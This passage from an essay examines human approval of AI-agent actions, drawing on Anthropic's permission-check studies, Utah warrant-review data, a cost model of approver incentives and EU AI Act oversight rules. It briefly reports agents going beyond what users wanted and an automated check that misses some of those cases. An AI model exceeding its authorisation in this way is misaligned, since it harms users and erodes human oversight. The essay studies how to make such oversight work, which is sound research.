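The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what, so they partly resembled people who answer to an unknown audience. But nobody had told them that they might have to justify an approval, and a dangerous command would not have damaged their own work. The study had no group that expected to justify its approvals, so it can't show whether accountability would have helped. It suggests that a vague awareness of being evaluated is not enough to ensure careful scrutiny.

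Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers can't fully assess the testers' judgement.

Many users were already avoiding the requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. This is much like an accounts employee giving standing approval to every invoice from a familiar supplier.

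Users who approve actions unread may still be paying attention. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. This approach suits software, where a developer can often undo a bad edit, better than bank transfers, which are harder to undo.

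### Three minutes for a search warrant

American police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home or a phone. An officer describes the facts in a sworn statement, and the judge decides whether they justify the search. Like the employee at the agent's screen, the judge gets information only from the side that wants approval.

De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 electronic warrant applications to 119 judges in Utah between March 2017 and January 2020. The judges approved 93 per cent of applications on first submission and 98 per cent eventually. Utah's software records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides it, so the researchers could measure how long each review took.

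| Decision | Number | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s |
| All | 33,465 | 3 min 3 s |

Judges spent less than a minute on one application in ten. The length of the officer's statement had almost no relationship to the time a judge spent on it (a correlation of 0.07). One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night, although the application contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts. To read all of it, the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute, while an ordinary adult reads about 240.

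Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly, and the warrant didn't say whose phone it was. Read literally, it allowed the police to seize any phone that fitted the description. The mistake probably did no harm, but a judge who had read the warrant would have seen it.

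A short review can still be careful. Judges know the forms well, and police officers who expect a judge to read their applications have a reason to send only good ones. De Figueiredo and colleagues could not tell how many applications deserved approval. They conclude that the judges do more than rubber-stamp, since the judges deny some applications and spend longer on those, but that the process probably misses subtler problems. Some of the extra time on denials may be spent typing, because the measured time includes entering a reason. KSL NewsRadio (2026) reports that members of Utah's judiciary have disputed the findings.

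Judges have little reason to expect questions about an approval. They are immune from lawsuits over their decisions, and they rarely learn whether a search found anything. Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence from a bad search, but in an older study of 7,500 cases in three other states, such requests succeeded in only 0.69 per cent of cases. A judge who denies an application must give a reason and may face the same officer again the next day, while approving one mostly means returning a form the officer has already filled in. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2019), groups in Utah responded to earlier figures by proposing that judges explain their approvals in writing too.

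However, weak accountability can't fully explain these reviews. Some judges took seven times as long as colleagues in the same district who worked under the same rules. The judges also had far fewer decisions to make than the users of an AI agent. They averaged 281 applications each in almost three years, a total that a developer who gets 100 requests a day would pass on the third day.

### The cost of each choice

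A simple model can show when an answerable approver would inspect a proposal. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it assumes that approvers choose whatever costs them least. It uses seven quantities:

- p is the chance that the proposed action is harmful.
- q is the chance that someone traces a wrong approval to the approver.
- L is the penalty if they do.
- s is the share of the penalty that the approver avoids through cover, by pointing out that the agent recommended the action.
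- K is what a wrong refusal costs the approver.
- c is the effort of inspecting.
- d is the chance that inspecting reveals a harmful action.

The expected costs to the approver are then:

approving unread: A = p × q × (1 − s) × L

refusing unread: (1 − p) × K

inspecting: c + (1 − d) × A

The last formula adds the effort of inspecting to the penalty for harmful actions that the inspection misses. It assumes that inspecting never makes a sound action look harmful.

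Suppose that 2 per cent of proposals are harmful and that inspection catches 60 per cent of those. Each inspection counts as a loss of 2 units, and each wrong refusal as a loss of 10. The table shows three ways of holding the approver accountable.

| Penalty, chance of tracing, cover | Approve unread | Inspect | Refuse unread | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units, 10%, half | 1.0 | 2.4 | 9.8 | Approve unread |
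| 1,000 units, 50%, half | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.8 | Inspect |
| 5,000 units, 50%, none | 50.0 | 22.0 | 9.8 | Refuse unread |

Making the approver more accountable helps up to a point, then does harm. Inspecting is better for the approver than approving unread only if A is more than c ÷ d, which is about 3.3 here. It is better than refusing unread only if A is less than ((1 − p) × K − c) ÷ (1 − d), which is 19.5. Below this range, the approver has too little to fear to bother inspecting. Above it, they refuse everything, because inspection misses 40 per cent of harmful actions and the risk of approving one is too great.

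The range disappears if c is more than d × (1 − p) × K, which is 5.9 units in this example. No penalty then makes inspecting the approver's best option. As the penalty rises, the approver switches directly from approving everything to refusing everything.

Real approvers can often see that some proposals are riskier than others. The next table keeps the penalty at 1,000 units and the cover at half, but varies the chance of harm.

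| Chance of tracing | Approves unread | Inspects | Refuses unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 6.7% risk | 6.7% to 26.7% | Above 26.7% |
| 50% | Below 1.3% risk | 1.3% to 7.3% | Above 7.3% |

More accountability makes the approver inspect proposals they used to approve unread, such as those with a 3 per cent risk. But it also makes them refuse proposals with a 10 per cent risk that they used to inspect, although nine out of ten of these are sound. A company would need to look at both ordinary and suspicious invoices to see the better scrutiny of the first and the defensive refusals of the second.

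The model doesn't account for the many employees who would ring the supplier because they don't want their company to lose £48,000, whatever happens to them. It also leaves out how people misjudge risks, follow habits and copy their colleagues. It is most useful for comparing designs, because it separates the different things a company can change to make approvers "accountable".

### Designing the approval step

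The table lists six designs, what each would change in the model, and whether anyone has tested it. "Automated aids" means experiments in which people received a machine's recommendations, and "elsewhere" means research on other decisions.

| Design | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | The approver knows of q and L in time to inspect | Tested with automated aids |
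| Random audits | Raises q | Tested only elsewhere |
| Auditors whose views are unknown | Removes a safe answer | Tested only elsewhere |
| Planted test cases | Raises p and makes tracing certain | Untested as an incentive |
| Counting both kinds of error | Raises K | Untested |
| Fewer requests | Raises p, may lower c | Untested in an experiment |

Telling approvers beforehand that they will have to answer for their decisions has the most relevant support. It reduced errors among the students in Skitka's flight simulator, though not measurably among pilots. The evidence that telling people late is worse comes from Tetlock's experiments on other topics. Early notice also costs a company almost nothing, since it can tell employees on their first day who will ask about their approvals and what that person will want to know.

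De Figueiredo and colleagues propose random audits for Utah's judges, citing research on taxes in which the threat of an outside review made people put in more effort. In one version, a second judge would review, in real time, every decision a colleague made in a randomly chosen hour. In another, judges would go through a sample of past decisions with police officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. A judge preparing for that meeting could not simply adopt the audience's view, because its members would hold different views. The researchers are sceptical of a minimum review time, because it would delay the police without making anyone read.

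What an audit examines matters more than how often it happens. Suppose that only one proposal in 500 is harmful, as in the earlier example of the two employees. If the penalty is 1,000 units and cover halves it, the expected penalty for approving unread is 1 unit, even if the company traces every wrong approval. Inspecting becomes worthwhile only at 3.3 units, so auditing only after losses is not enough in this case.

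An auditor who asks whether the employee made the check avoids this problem. If the auditor looks at one approval in ten and an employee who didn't ring the supplier loses more than 20 units, the expected loss from approving without a call is more than 2 units. That outweighs the effort of inspecting, however rare fraud is. An employee who refuses unread still loses nearly 10 units, so has no reason to refuse instead. The auditor should treat refusals made without a call the same way, though, or employees could avoid the audit by refusing.

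This is only a prediction from the model. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, random demands for justification did not improve accuracy, although the participants had nobody to phone.

Only laboratory experiments on other topics have shown that hiding the auditor's views works. To hide their views in the accounts department, the auditor would have to question approvals and refusals equally often and avoid commenting on whether the department is too slow or too lax. Rotating auditors might also help, since employees take time to learn what each one objects to.

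Planted test cases could deal directly with the rarity of harm. A company might insert one fake request in every hundred that has no effect if approved. If the penalty for missing a test is 400 units, the expected penalty for approving a request unread rises by about 4 units. That would move the employee in the first row of the first table from approving unread to inspecting. The company would also learn how many harmful proposals its approvers catch, which approval rates don't show.

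Anthropic planted a command to measure scrutiny, but nobody has shown that employees check requests more carefully when they expect such tests. Employees might learn to recognise the fakes, for example if every fake invoice came from an invented supplier. If the tests contain only harmful requests, employees may also protect themselves by refusing anything odd. Their employer could also plant legitimate requests that look suspicious, such as an invoice from a real supplier that has changed banks, and count how often employees refuse them without checking.

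Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, gives a reason to repeat such tests. He reports from his own research that people who received direct answers from an AI system relied on it more over time and became worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. A test in an employee's first week might therefore overstate how many errors they will catch after a year.

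Most of the other designs work only if the company counts wrong refusals. Suppose nobody checks whether refused payments were sound, so that the employee loses only 2 units for a wrong refusal instead of 10. An employee who refuses unread then loses 1.96 units, while one who inspects loses at least 2, so the employee never inspects, whatever the penalty for a wrong approval. To prevent this, a second employee could ring the suppliers behind a random sample of refusals, without investigating every one. Managers also have to avoid criticising a justified call that found nothing, since the outcome effect would otherwise add to what the employee loses by inspecting.

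Sending approvers fewer requests may improve scrutiny more than any change in penalties. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, and software can safely approve 800 of the harmless ones, such as payments to accounts the company has used for years. The approver then sees only 200 proposals, including all 20 harmful ones, so the chance that each is harmful rises from 2 to 10 per cent. The expected penalty for approving unread becomes five times as large, and the approver in the first row of the first table starts to inspect, although the company hasn't changed the penalty or the audits.

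This works only if the software is right about the 800. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. One careless approval can therefore cause the check to allow later actions that no person sees.

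Anthropic therefore doesn't recommend the check as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. Similarly, one engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the check handle all of his own coding but goes back to approving actions himself when the agent's work affects other teams. An accounts department could have a person approve new suppliers and changed bank details.

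Nobody has run an experiment that varies the number of requests and measures both kinds of error. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers and the higher rejection rate for plans are suggestive, but neither compares similar people with different workloads. Anthropic also found that flagged sessions contained serious unintended harm more than twice as often with manual approval as with the automated check. But users chose which to use, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

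### Everyone knows the company wants speed

A company buys an AI agent to get work done faster, so its approvers can guess that it wants them to approve quickly. An auditor can keep an open mind about each payment, but an approver also answers to a manager who counts invoices per hour, and the approver knows what that manager wants.

Spatola argues that in government offices, productivity targets and a system that is usually right make it reasonable for officials to stop questioning the system, so they end up approving its output while remaining formally responsible. Time pressure did harm in Haduong and Smith's hotel review experiment, which supports part of this argument.

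American federal courts hold judges accountable for speed with a "six-month list", which is meant to motivate them to decide cases faster. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite two studies of such deadlines, both of which found that judges sped up. One found that judges also appeared to make more mistakes, while the other had mixed results on mistakes.

In the model, an hourly target increases the effort of inspecting. If that effort rises from 2 to 6 units, inspecting is never the approver's best option, and a bigger penalty for wrong approvals will only produce refusals. If the target also raises the loss from a wrong refusal to 20 units, because refusals hold up the queue, inspecting can again be the best option, but only when the loss from approving unread exceeds 10 units, three times the previous threshold. An audit that was strong enough to make approvers inspect before the target came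 in may therefore be too weak afterwards.

The objection is correct, but it applies to setting a target and an audit for the same requests. A company can leave changes of bank details out of the hourly count, or credit employees for the ten minutes a phone call takes. If it isn't willing to do either, it has decided how carefully it wants employees to check, and the auditor's questions will mostly determine who takes the blame.

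### Blame for what the approver can't control

Madeleine Elish examines that possibility in her work on the "moral crumple zone", which she named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a light on the control panel misled operators into thinking a valve had closed when it was stuck open. An approver who relies on an agent's incomplete explanation of a payment is in a similar position.

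In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring human oversight can therefore make matters worse, because it makes faulty algorithms seem legitimate and shifts responsibility away from the officials who adopted them. He proposes that agencies first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

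The model supports this argument for approvers who have no useful way to inspect. With the original figures, no penalty can make inspection the approver's best choice unless it catches at least 20 per cent of harmful actions. Suppose the employee has only the agent's screen to go on, with no independent phone number to call, and reading the screen carefully would catch one fraud in ten. Blaming them for losses would lead them to approve everything or refuse everything, and neither would really be their fault.

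Better inspection tools would change this more than higher penalties would. If the screen showed the phone number from the original contract, a call might cost 1 unit and catch 90 per cent of frauds. Inspecting would then be the approver's lowest-cost choice for any A between 1.1 and 88. The approver in the third row of the first table, who had been refusing everything, falls within that range and would inspect instead.

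Elish's and Green's arguments are compatible with holding approvers accountable for things they control, such as whether they made the call. The arguments count against judging an approver by losses that the call could not have prevented, and against holding only the approver accountable. If planted tests show that approvers catch one harmful proposal in twenty, the manager who chose to rely on them should be the one who has to explain.

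### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 is addressed mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems, which must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

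Article 26, *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In the model, these requirements should make inspection easier and more likely to reveal harm. They also address some of Elish's concern, since deployers could not lawfully assign oversight to a person without authority or support.

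Neither article requires overseers to justify their decisions to anyone. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a company can choose whether to audit its approvers, what to ask them and how to treat their mistakes. It could meet the training and authority requirements even if its approvers expect to be questioned only about delays, or not at all.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that recent amendments left this general date in place. But the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates:

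- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates

An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore come under the oversight rules in December 2027. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so the company would still have to work out who questions the employee deciding about the £48,000 and what they ask.
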